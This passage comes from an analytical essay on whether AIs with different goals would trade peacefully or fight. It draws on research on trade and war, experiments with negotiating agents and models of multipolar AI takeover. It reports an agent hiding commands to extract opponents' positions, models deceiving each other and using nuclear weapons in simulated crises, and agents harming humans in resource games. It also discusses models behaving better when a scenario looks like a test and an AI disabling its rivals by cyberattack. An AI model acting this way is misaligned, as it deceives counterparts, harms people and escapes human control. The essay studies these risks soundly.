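|---|---|
| All trade at its 2000 level | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| All trade at its 1970 level | 3.67% |

More trade between neighbouring countries reduced the risk of conflict between them, but their increased trade with the rest of the world raised it by more. Overall, the growth in trade from 1970 to 2000 raised the risk of conflict between neighbours by 21% and had almost no effect on the risk between countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

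The harmful effect of openness to world trade held up in nearly every check. The benefit of trade between the two countries was less certain, and it disappeared when Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself at other times. They attribute this to poor records of trade between enemies. Oneal and Russett, by contrast, found that more trade in the world as a whole made conflict less likely for every pair. Openness may also have a benefit that the table doesn't show. In a follow-up, Martin and Mayer report that openness gives governments a stronger political reason to sign trade agreements, because war with any one partner would do less economic damage and is therefore a greater risk.

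For AIs, then, a large market with many interchangeable suppliers might do little to protect any one supplier. Complementary demands protect an AI even when others could replace it as a trading partner. If the theorem prover leaves the wetland restorer alone because it has no use for wetlands, it will still have no use for them after it finds a new trading partner.

### Oil, land and nitrates

Resources that several states want and an army can reach are a more direct cause of war. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, predict that two countries are more likely to fight if one has oil, especially if the oil lies near the border, where an invader can seize it more easily. If both have oil, the danger is greatest when one country's fields are near the border and the other's are far away, since the country with the distant fields has much to gain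 from an invasion and little to lose. They measured the distance from oilfields to borders and found that the presence and location of oil helped predict conflicts after the Second World War.

The political scientists Paul Senese and John Vasquez found that territorial disputes are more likely than other disputes to escalate to war. These disputes are also harder to resolve, and arming or seeking allies tends to make them worse. Land combines several of the obstacles to a deal. Almost every state can use it, it can give its holder a military advantage, and people often refuse to divide it. We can't tell from the statistics which of these matters most. If the main obstacle is people's refusal to divide land, AIs might avoid the problem, but they would still want sites with cheap power, and holding those sites would still make them stronger.

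War can break out even when only one side wants to consume the resource. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) models a country that owns a limited stock of something like oil but gets no benefit from consuming it. It sells the oil to a second country, which can also build up an army and invade. An invasion destroys part of the stock, and the invader keeps the rest.

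The two countries' demands are about as complementary as demands can be, but the buyer may still attack to avoid paying. With goods X and Y, each side could start with the good it preferred, but here the seller starts with the good the buyer wants. Wanting different things prevents conflict only once each side holds what it values, and reaching that point requires either a treaty or a series of sales that one side may prefer to end early.

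The danger grows if buyers can't easily do without the resource. Suppose the price quadruples whenever the supply halves. Half the stock is then worth twice as much as the whole stock was, so the prize for an invader grows as the oil runs out. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that demand for oil is broadly like this. If many small firms sell the oil, each ignores the effect of its sales on the risk of war. Once the firms expect an invasion, they sell faster to avoid losing their stock, and the growing scarcity brings the invasion closer. In the extreme case, war starts in the model's first period.

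The seller's government can sometimes prevent this by taking control and selling more slowly. But it can't commit to fair future prices, so the buyer has to keep an army to get good terms, and the seller pays for that army through the terms it offers. If the army becomes expensive enough, war can break out where it wouldn't have under a free market.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their theory with the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. Chile and Bolivia had long disagreed about their border in the Atacama Desert without fighting over it. Then European farmers began to want the desert's guano and nitrates as fertiliser. In 1866 the two countries agreed to share the proceeds from guano equally, and in 1872 they agreed to regulate the industry together. These efforts failed, and the victorious Chile later drew almost half of its government revenue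 from nitrates. All three governments wanted the money that foreigners would pay, so their demands were not complementary. Even so, Chile and Bolivia had agreed on a division of the proceeds that could have avoided a war, but they did not keep to it.

### Britain and Germany, Japan and the United States

In 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany was one of Britain's largest. The gains from this trade did not keep them from going to war with each other in 1914. Trade was not the immediate issue, since the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and Britain joined after Germany invaded Belgium.

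The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in 1996 that states care more about the trade they expect in future than the trade they have now. German industry relied on imported raw materials, and Britain, France and Russia controlled large empires that they could close to German business. On Copeland's account, German leaders expected their access to get worse, so they did not think peace would guarantee continued prosperity. They also expected Russia to become stronger, which gave them a reason for preventive war.

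Japan's case fits the theory better. The United States supplied roughly four-fifths of Japan's oil. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil shipments. Japan had about two years of reserves. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, but Japan's leaders refused. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

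The earlier example of a good that yields benefits in every period shows why expectations matter. If an AI values the next period at 0.9 times the present one, trade worth 0.1 in each period adds 1 to the value of peace as long as the AI expects it to last. If it expects an embargo from the next period on, the same trade adds only 0.1. The 1941 embargo also made waiting more dangerous for Japan, which would grow weaker every month. The United States had such a powerful threat because Japan gained so much from buying American oil. An AI that relied on a rival for electricity would be open to similar pressure.

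Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory and found no support for it. They compared pairs of states whose trade had stayed high for seven years with pairs whose trade had reached a high level by steady growth or steady decline. If states expect past trends to continue, the pairs with declining trade should be the most dangerous. Yet their estimated yearly risk of a fatal dispute was 0.55%, slightly below the 0.58% for steady trade and the 0.61% for growing trade. But a seven-year trend is a crude measure of what leaders expect, and it would miss an embargo that a government imposed within months. Case studies can show that leaders worried about supplies, but not how often leaders with the same worries kept the peace.

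### Why single wars are hard to explain

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that bargaining theory can't explain why one crisis ends in war and a similar one does not. If rational parties fight because one has misjudged what the other will accept, no warning sign can have been visible beforehand, since that party would have noticed it and made a better offer. Their offers already reflect what both sides know, so only what they could not know separates war from peace. Researchers can identify states that might fight, but predicting which crises become wars may be little better than guessing. Gartzke considers this especially damaging to case studies, which would include those of 1914 and 1941.

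The argument seems to threaten the third premise as well. Both sides know roughly what they gain from trade, so they might adjust their offers and fight as often as before. *Globalization and Peace* (Schneider and Barbieri, 1999) reports that the latest formal models predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, or even increase it. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) calls the usual account of how economic ties prevent war implausible. It argues instead that close economic ties help states send credible signals. A state that gives up valuable business over a dispute shows how much it cares about the outcome, so its rival can learn this without a war.

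But the premise still holds in Gartzke's own example, a version of Fearon's 100-dollar game in which each side has an even chance of winning a war and fighting would cost A 20 dollars. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 dollars, and only B knows it. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war. Gartzke writes that A's best demand is one that a B with average costs would barely accept, so that war and peace are equally likely. Here that demand is 75 dollars, which earns A 52.50 on average. But A does better by demanding 65, which earns it 54.50 on average and lowers the chance of war to 30%, because B then fights only if its cost is below 15.

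If war would also end a trade worth 5 dollars to each side, A's best demand is still 65, but the chance of war falls to 20%. If the trade is worth 15 dollars to each, the chance falls to zero. If B alone would lose 10 dollars of trade, the chance is again 20%, but A's best demand rises to 70. Larger gains from peace make war rarer, though nobody can say in advance which crisis will end in war.

Gartzke also doubts that commitment problems cause many wars. If a state fights because it can't trust a rising rival, it is hard to see how fighting would make it trust the rival enough to stop. Either the two sides reach a settlement they could have reached beforehand, or they fight until one of them can't continue. Gartzke expects most states to avoid fighting to that point because it is so destructive. But a war can change who holds power, as in the one-good example, and the winner then needs no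 promise from the loser. Such wars may also be less destructive for AIs, if the winner can take over the loser's data centres intact.

### From states to AIs

States want mostly the same things, including land, security and income. They trade largely because they have different resources and skills, many of which a conqueror could seize. Complementary demands remove more of the motive for conquest. Studies of trade among states don't directly measure the effect of such demands, and may understate how much they would promote peace among AIs.

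The closest thing to such a measure, how similarly countries vote in the United Nations, is less encouraging. Martin and colleagues found that countries that vote alike have fewer disputes with each other, even after accounting for their trade and alliances. If similar votes reflect similar goals, states with different goals have more disputes. But many votes are about how everyone should behave, so they resemble moral causes more than a desire for oil or land. They are therefore better evidence about AIs with goals for the whole world than about one AI that proves theorems and another that restores wetlands.

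Some of the findings depend on facts about states that AIs might not share. Democracy's large effect presumably requires voters who can remove their leaders. Distance matters because armies have to cross land, while an AI could attack a rival's computers from anywhere. The size of the trade effect reflects how quickly merchants, insurers and governments react to a dispute. AIs might replace a lost supplier within hours, in which case trade would restrain them less.

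Other findings apply to any parties that can bargain and fight. Trade gives a party an added reason to avoid war only if the war would interrupt the trade and the party expects it to continue otherwise. A buyer, whether a government or an AI, may prefer seizing a resource to paying for it. Some crises are also unpredictable because the parties have private information, although AIs that could inspect each other might have fewer of these crises.

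Oneal and Russett note that wars now rarely end a state's existence, so even a loser can rebuild and trade again. A conflict between AIs might eliminate the loser, in which case the accumulated risk would matter more than the risk in any one year. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of at least one fatal dispute in a century is about 58% at an annual risk of 0.86%, and about 44% at 0.58%.

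## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers can change what each AI agent wants and repeat the same encounter thousands of times, which is impossible with a historical conflict such as the First World War. The stakes are tiny compared with those of a war, but the experiments can test whether agents that want different things find the gains from trade, and how readily agents become hostile to each other.

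### Agents that learned to barter

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained agents in a simulated orchard. The agents started with no prior knowledge of the game and learned from rewards by trial and error. Half were apple farmers, which could pick apples from a ripe tree at once but had only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. They earned 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The other half were banana farmers, with the opposite skills and rewards, so each kind was good at picking the fruit the other preferred.

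An agent could offer fruit for trade, such as two apples for one banana, and if a nearby agent was making a compatible offer, the software swapped their fruit. The farmers soon learned to grow what they were good at growing and trade it for what they liked. Every price they could offer, from three apples for one banana to one apple for three bananas, left both sides better off than eating their own crop. The agents settled on one apple for one banana when apple and banana trees were equally common, and on three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common.

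Whether trade appeared depended on details that had little to do with how much the farmers could gain from it. In the main version, an agent lost points if it went more than 30 steps without eating. When the researchers removed this penalty, trade almost disappeared and the agents earned less. Apple farmers spent most of their effort slowly gathering their own bananas and ate fruit as soon as they had it, so they rarely carried any to offer. Trade came back, though more slowly, when the researchers also stopped farmers from picking their favourite fruit themselves. Agents that can get what they want on their own, even inefficiently, may never discover that trading would work better.

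Theft was impossible in the main version because the software moved both sides' fruit at the same moment. In two other versions the agents could only drop fruit on the ground or hand it over, and nothing obliged the other agent to give anything back. The agents almost immediately stopped using these actions, so there was neither theft nor trade. The automatic swap therefore guaranteed what the fourth premise of the argument for peace assumes, that each party can count on the others to keep a deal. Johanson and colleagues note that property rights and social norms provide this assurance among people. The agents differed in skills as well as tastes, so the study can't separate the effect of complementary demands from that of comparative advantage.

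The agents' failure to trade without the swap may reflect how they learned. Agents trained with an older algorithm failed to trade even with the swap. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that could leave goods on the ground did learn to pair up and exchange them in four trials out of five. In the fifth, one agent got in the way of two others. One of the pair learned to drop some of its surplus to lure the intruder away, and then traded with its partner. The study compares this to tolerated theft, in which an owner gives up food because it isn't worth defending.

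In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Tobias Baumann (2022) tested how enforcement affects cooperation. Simple learning agents playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma mostly learned to defect, but they learned to cooperate when a separate planning agent gave them extra rewards and penalties. When the planner stopped intervening, the agents kept cooperating in some games but not in others.

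### Whether language models find the trade

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human bargaining, so they don't need to discover the idea of exchange, but they still have to detect that the other party ranks the issues differently. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and conducted about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, they haggled over the price of a chair. The other two, over a tenancy and a job, covered several issues, so both parties could gain by trading concessions.

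If larger gains from peace make conflict rarer, the agents should have reached deals more often when they negotiated over several issues than when they haggled only over price. By the counts in the tournament's statistical tables, they reached a deal in about 69% of the multi-issue negotiations and 68% of the negotiations over the price of a chair. This is weak evidence against the third premise, because the scenarios also differed in other ways and failing to agree on the price of a chair is very different from going to war. But it does suggest that room for mutual gain doesn't produce agreement by itself.

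Once the agents agreed on a multi-issue deal, its total value to the two sides typically varied by only about 2%. Either most agents found the good trades or the scenarios left little room to miss them. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report the highest total available, so it is hard to tell which. Agents whose instructions stressed warmth reached more deals but got slightly less out of each one. Agents told to be dominant got more for themselves and slightly reduced the total. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites research that found a similar pattern in people, for whom an agreeable manner was a handicap in haggling but not in negotiations with room for joint gains. The best all-round agent reasoned at length about both sides' priorities before negotiating. It reached a deal 81% of the time and created more value than 99% of its competitors.

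In theory, a party can profit by misstating its priorities. The tournament did not measure how often agents did this, although at least one entrant instructed an agent to lie, deceive and manipulate. The agent that claimed the most value instead hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their positions, then pressed them for terms close to their limits. Its opponents rated it among the worst agents to deal with. An AI that can extract a rival's priorities this way doesn't need the rival to share them willingly, but it gives the rival good reason to stop talking to it.

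Later models have a similar weakness in finding trades. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks, such as renting a flat or ordering a meal. Each agent had private weights for the price and other terms, and kept notes on what the other side seemed to want. Price works like a shared input because every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses, so only the other terms can increase their combined gain. Suppose a longer lease is worth $60 a month to a landlord, and the tenant would need a rent cut of at least $20 a month to accept it. Both gain from any cut between $20 and $60.

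The models usually reached an agreement but often missed trades of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 42.3 out of 100. The score also penalises slow and failed negotiations, so it doesn't mean the agents captured 42% of the possible gain. Scores were an average of 5.7 points lower in markets with more participants than in negotiations between one buyer and one seller. Newer models may already do better.

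To keep the peace, a deal only has to be better for each side than fighting, even if it isn't the best one available. Missed trades are therefore most dangerous when both sides overestimate how well they would do in a war.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a test that closely resembles the example with goods X and Y. Two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods, and each agent values a unit of its favourite at 2 and a unit of the other good at 1. If each takes its favourite, the total value is 400, whereas an even split gives 300. The paper predicts that language models will tend to choose the even split, because it looks fair, unless they are guided by a set procedure. This is still only a prediction, since the paper presents the test as a design that is ready to run.

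### Agents that trade for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used people's real preferences, whereas researchers invented the preferences in most of these studies. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy. Each employee was then represented by an agent with a $100 budget, which traded on a shared message board. Nobody could step in once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

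The gains came from differences in what people wanted, since some people bought things that others no longer wanted. Money also helped, because everyone would accept it as payment. But after an interview of less than ten minutes, the agents did not always have a good sense of what their owners wanted, and one bought a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had. The experiment also did not measure how many good trades the agents missed.

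Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the results once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Instructions mattered more in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, where every agent ran on the same model.

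These agents traded under conditions close to those that Ricardo's theorem assumes. They could refuse any offer, they couldn't take anything by force, and their owners worked for the company that ran the market and had promised to carry out the deals. The results show that language models can find gains from trade when property is secure, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent would choose trade if it could seize what it wanted.

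### Simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two 2024 studies that put language models in military crises. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The experts faced no real losses either, so the lack of real stakes can't fully explain the models' greater aggression.

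In Payne's own, longer simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then, without seeing the other's choice, picked one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

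Threats rarely worked. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other backed down only 25% of the time. This fits Clifton's warning that the ability to make credible threats could increase losses from conflict. The models also misled each other about their intentions. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than announced. Its opponents did not adjust, even though they had a record of its earlier moves.

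Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline but won 75% when there was one, mainly because it became much more willing to escalate. In Salib and Goldstein's calculation, trade restrains an attacker only while enough exchanges remain, and a deadline similarly cuts off future interactions. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the two effects are hard to separate.

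In games about shifting power, the models' arguments always favored acting before the balance changed. This fits the theory of preventive war, but it may only reflect the instructions. In one of these games, the rising power was told in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again.

The simulation provides little evidence about complementary demands. Both leaders wanted control of territory and every game ended with a winner, so there was little scope for a settlement that gave each side what it valued most. The refusal to make concessions is still a bad sign, because agents with different priorities would reach such a settlement by trading concessions. But that refusal may be less general than it looks, since language models routinely give way on price and other terms in commercial negotiations.

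### Competing for the same resources

Resource games bear more directly on what AIs would do when their needs overlap. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gathered energy on a map and could share it or attack each other. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around once they had plenty of energy and could not reproduce any further, while agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Although the environment was the same, only the GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved as if their goal could be satisfied. A developer who wants an AI to accept a limited share may therefore have to test whether it does, since the task alone doesn't determine when an agent will stop seeking more.

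*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) varied the scarcity of resources. Its agents could share resources fairly, transfer them to one another, or exploit them in ways that harmed humans. Some models almost never behaved unethically, but others did so up to 36 times in a single simulation, even when resources were abundant.

The closest thing to a test of the first premise is an auction experiment described in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on how AI agents behave. Agents with different objectives settled into separate niches, and did so more strongly when they had more to spend. In another experiment in the survey, agents competing in a market both imitated each other and tried to stand out, and the leaders tended to pull further ahead. Different goals can therefore lead agents to seek different things, but pressure to copy a successful rival works against this.

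A direct test would vary how much the agents' demands overlap and count how often they attack. None of these experiments does that, and a search of papers since 2025 found no other that does, though one may exist. The two-good example gives predictions for such a test. Suppose an agent can accept an even deal or start a fight that would reduce its payoff by 0.1. If its chance of winning is 65%, it should fight when both sides want the same goods, but not when they have opposite tastes, even if a shared input carries 80% of the value. At 75%, it should fight in the shared-input case too, and stay at peace only if the overlap is small. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes experiments that vary the scope for joint gains and each side's power at the same time. Adding an option to attack would make them direct tests.

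The results would still depend on where the agents' goals come from. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations among several language models, a prompt assigns one party 44 points for its favourite option on noise controls and 26 for its second priority, on jobs. A model that pursues those points is following an instruction, and a different prompt would give it different goals. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models debating each other hardly competed unless explicitly prompted to. With that instruction, they boasted more and became more inflammatory and aggressive. Such experiments are better evidence of what models can do in an assigned role than of what AIs would want without one. DeepMind's fruit farmers acquired their tastes through training on rewards rather than from a prompt, but they were far less capable than language models.

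The models also lose nothing themselves when a simulated country suffers losses. In the bargaining model of war, the losses from war make a peaceful deal better than fighting, and in a simulation those losses exist only in the text. This could make models more reckless than an AI with something to protect. Simulations could also hide dangerous behaviour if a model acts with more restraint when a scenario looks like a test.

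*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even when agents share a goal, which matters for interpreting experiments where every agent runs on the same model. Similar training might give agents common habits that make deals easier, so tests like Project Deal could overstate how well AIs from rival developers would cooperate. But similar training doesn't make agents peaceful once a prompt sets them against each other. In the one game where Claude played against itself in Payne's simulation, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh.

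## Many parties, unequal strength and those left out

Most of the examples so far have involved two AIs, but when there are three, two can join forces against the other. Suppose that A, B and C each hold a third of a single good, and that any two of them are strong enough to take the third's share. If A and B take C's share and split it, each moves from 0.33 to 0.5, a gain of about 0.17. Now suppose that there are three goods and each agent holds its own favourite, which it weights at 0.8, with the other two weighted at 0.1 each. C's good is then worth only 0.1 to A or to B, so each gains 0.05 by taking half of it. If each attacker loses 0.06 in the attack, attacking is worthwhile when all three agents want the same good but not when each prefers a different one.

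Most of the temptation to attack returns when the parties need the same input. Suppose that all three also need energy, which carries 80% of the weight, and that each holds a third of it. If A and B seize and split what C has, each gains about 0.14, almost as much as with a single good. The same pattern appears when an attack is risky. The last row of the table assumes that a failed attack leaves the attackers with nothing and that a successful one causes no losses.

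| | One good | Three goods, different favourites | Different favourites and a shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's payoff at peace | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Each attacker's gain if two dispossess the third | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Chance of success above which two would attack | 67% | 94% | 75% |

Coalitions over a single prize also tend to be unstable. After A and B have taken everything, C can offer B 60% of the good to change sides. A then has nothing, so it can offer C half, which is more than the 40% C would have kept. This can go on forever, because in any division some pair holds two-thirds or less and would gain by taking the rest. In game theory, the stable divisions form the core, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines as the outcomes in which no coalition can guarantee all its members more. When attackers lose nothing by attacking, the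 core of the single-good dispute is empty. If each attacker loses 0.06, it is still empty, but when the three agents have different favourite goods, the core with that same loss contains the deal in which each agent keeps its favourite.

AIs can also use energy and computing power to attack each other. *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010) describes the economist James Jordan's pillage games, in which a coalition grows stronger whenever all its members grow richer. If A and B seize C's energy, they are better placed to attack a fourth AI, but seizing C's wetlands would give them no such advantage.

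### Why distrust can protect the weakest

An AI that joins an attack on another may be attacked next. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies groups in which the stronger side always wins and nobody can make a binding promise to spare an ally. In this model, three members can often share power stably, but two almost never can. If A and B eliminate C, the stronger of them can then eliminate the other, so the weaker one does better to refuse at the start.

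Four members with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3 can also share power, because none has a safe partner for an attack. If any of the smaller three disappeared, the strongest would outweigh the remaining two and could remove them. The smaller three have a combined strength of 21, enough to defeat the strongest, but the member with 11 could then defeat the other two.

This protection remains even when the parties have different tastes. In the example with three favourites, A would gain 0.05 by helping B dispossess C, and another 0.15 by then turning on B. If the losses from fighting are small enough to make the first attack worthwhile, betraying B is worthwhile too, provided A is sure to win. B should therefore be just as wary of A as if they wanted the same good.

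Distrust protects less well when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, assume that attackers with total strength $a$ defeat defenders with total strength $d$ with probability

$$\frac{a^{\alpha}}{a^{\alpha} + d^{\alpha}},$$

where a higher $\alpha$ makes strength more decisive. If $\alpha$ is 2 and three rivals are equally strong, two of them defeat the third 80% of the time. When they share a single good, each attacker can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.33 it has at peace. With three different favourites, each can expect only 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, which is less than the 0.8 it already has. With the shared input, the attack pays again.

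Polborn and Polborn find that most three-way divisions of power are unstable, and that nearly equal ones are especially fragile. Stability requires large differences in strength among all three parties and fights whose outcomes are neither too random nor too predictable. But the players in their model can't pay each other to stay at peace, and all want the same spoils of office. Their main historical example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin died in 1924. Stalin joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin and others against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally removed Bukharin's group too.

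States provide some similar evidence. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three systems of three great powers, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century, and argues that such systems are more warlike than those with two powers or with many. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. If one power suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. Three cases cannot establish how often this happens, but in a world of three AIs, one that lost a large data centre to an accident would have reason to worry about both of the others.

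### Whether several AIs would remain

A world with several powerful AIs might also end before any of these coalitions could form, because the first AI to become powerful might disable the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. The first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second AI appears some time later and prepares a defence. The first AI prevails if

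$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}.$$

The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so that time does not affect the outcome. If the second AI is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare will succeed easily. If it is about 15 days behind and the attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the second AI is almost certain to be ready in time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the leader's closest rivals are one month behind, any attack that took less than a month to prepare would succeed.

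Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that the first AI would have the advantage. A cyberattack needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both sides search only a little, they are unlikely to find the same flaw, which favours the attacker. With enough effort, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift to the defender.

The first AI might still hold back if a failed attack would bring retaliation or the loss of trade, and it would be more cautious if it did not know that it was first. More rivals make caution more likely, because a would-be ruler has to defeat them all. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59% chance of defeating all five. The chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software with the same flaw. Partly for this reason, and partly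 because variety adds opportunities for trade, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a more varied population of AIs may be harder for one AI to conquer. They add that variety might make it harder to align them all with human interests by the same method.

The model assumes that AIs do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that the second AI has no reason to make concessions, since the first would still gain by attacking afterwards. But they allow that the first AI might keep a deal if it stood to gain a lot from trade. Complementary demands could also lead it to keep a deal, since an AI that already holds its favourite good is content unless it is almost certain to win. In the basic model, though, a fast enough attack always succeeds, and an AI that is certain to win is the least likely to stay content.

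How long a lead lasts also depends on how quickly AIs can improve themselves. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that a single winner is likely only if the leader can double its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If capability doubles every six months, a one-month lead makes the leader about 12% more capable than its rivals. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader about twenty times as capable. The essay tentatively argues that such fast growth is unlikely, because developers need months to train a new model, and chips and power stations take time to build. It describes a cyberattack as the fastest way to turn a lead into control, and argues that gaining enough money or political influence would probably take too long in a close race.

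Uncertainty about who is ahead is itself dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make the balance of power harder to judge and raise fears that it was shifting. The paper adds that a state with a decisive lead could replace anarchy, in which no power stands above the states, with hierarchy. The dominant state would then be able to enforce promises, but it would not have to make any itself.

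Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that several AIs are safer than one because at least one is more likely to share human values. If each AI has an independent one-in-ten chance of sharing them, the figure they use, ten AIs have a 65% chance of including at least one that does. Adding AIs improves the odds much less if developers train them all alike. More AIs can also make conflict more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) points out that a single AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the whole system. If each of ten AIs has an independent 5% chance of being willing to try, there is a 40% chance that at least one is.

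### A peace that leaves humans worse off

Even a lasting peace among AIs might not be good for humans. Mohseni's model has two parties, humans and AIs, and compares what each gets with two baselines. The first is what it would get if bargaining failed, called its disagreement point. The second is what it would have if the other party did not exist, which for humans means life before AI. People who hope that humans and AIs will need each other usually expect humans to end up above the second baseline, better off than they would be without AI.

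In the model, the two parties divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get at least a share $\bar{x}$, which maintains the labour, institutions and infrastructure it depends on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction $\theta$ of the full level, so $\theta$ measures its independence. Humans need a share $x_h$ to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cares nothing for humans, exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only when

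$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as before. Suppose also that a tenth is enough to keep them working. If the AI can produce 70% as much without human help, it would give up to 30% of the resources to keep that help, and both sides can gain. If it can produce 85% as much without human help, it would give up at most 15%, which is enough to keep humans working but not enough for them to live as well as before. Doubling the AI's overall capability wouldn't change these limits, because it would double what the AI makes both with human help and without it.

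When the AI and humans can both gain from cooperating, the AI may still take nearly all of the gain. Suppose it can produce 70% as much alone as with humans, and bargains so well that it gives them only the tenth needed to keep them working. On the curve Mohseni uses for human welfare, this leaves humans with about 62% of the welfare they had before AI. They accept if a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with only 50%. The deal is peaceful and efficient, but humans would have been better off if the AI had never existed.

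Humans also have leverage if they can harm the AI. If the AI no longer needs them, they can keep their old standard of living only if it would lose more than a fifth of what it could produce in a breakdown. A fixed amount of damage deters the AI less as its output grows. Damage equal to 30% of its output today would equal only 3% after output had grown tenfold.

Mohseni expects rival AIs to bid up the price of human help, but only as far as the value of that help. If the AIs are 70% independent of human help, competition raises the human share from 10% to 30%, and people end up about 23% better off than before AI. At 85% independence, competition raises the share only to 15%, which leaves people about 17% worse off. Comparative advantage has the same limit, because it implies that human help is worth something, but not that it is worth enough to keep people from ending up worse off. Competition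 also disappears if the AIs are copies of one model and bargain as one, or if they agree not to outbid each other, which a firm peace would make easier.

Competition among humans, by contrast, weakens their bargaining position. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could therefore do well while most people did badly. Thompson's zinc producers were better off in one respect because they could move to a rival AI's territory.

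Mohseni accepts that an AI with no use for what humans own might leave them alone. Humans would then keep what they had even if bargaining failed. This applies the argument for complementary demands to humans, and shared inputs weaken it in the same way. An AI that outbids people for land and energy can make them poorer without fighting them.

Economic growth might mean that supporting humans would take only a very small share of an AI's resources, but as Yudkowsky argued about sunlight, that doesn't give the AI a reason to do it. Mohseni concludes that once humans have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. If its goals are insatiable, it has to care more and more as its capability grows, until only near-perfect alignment is enough. A satiable AI needs to care much less, but if people also want to be able to correct it, it must still care enough to accept correction.

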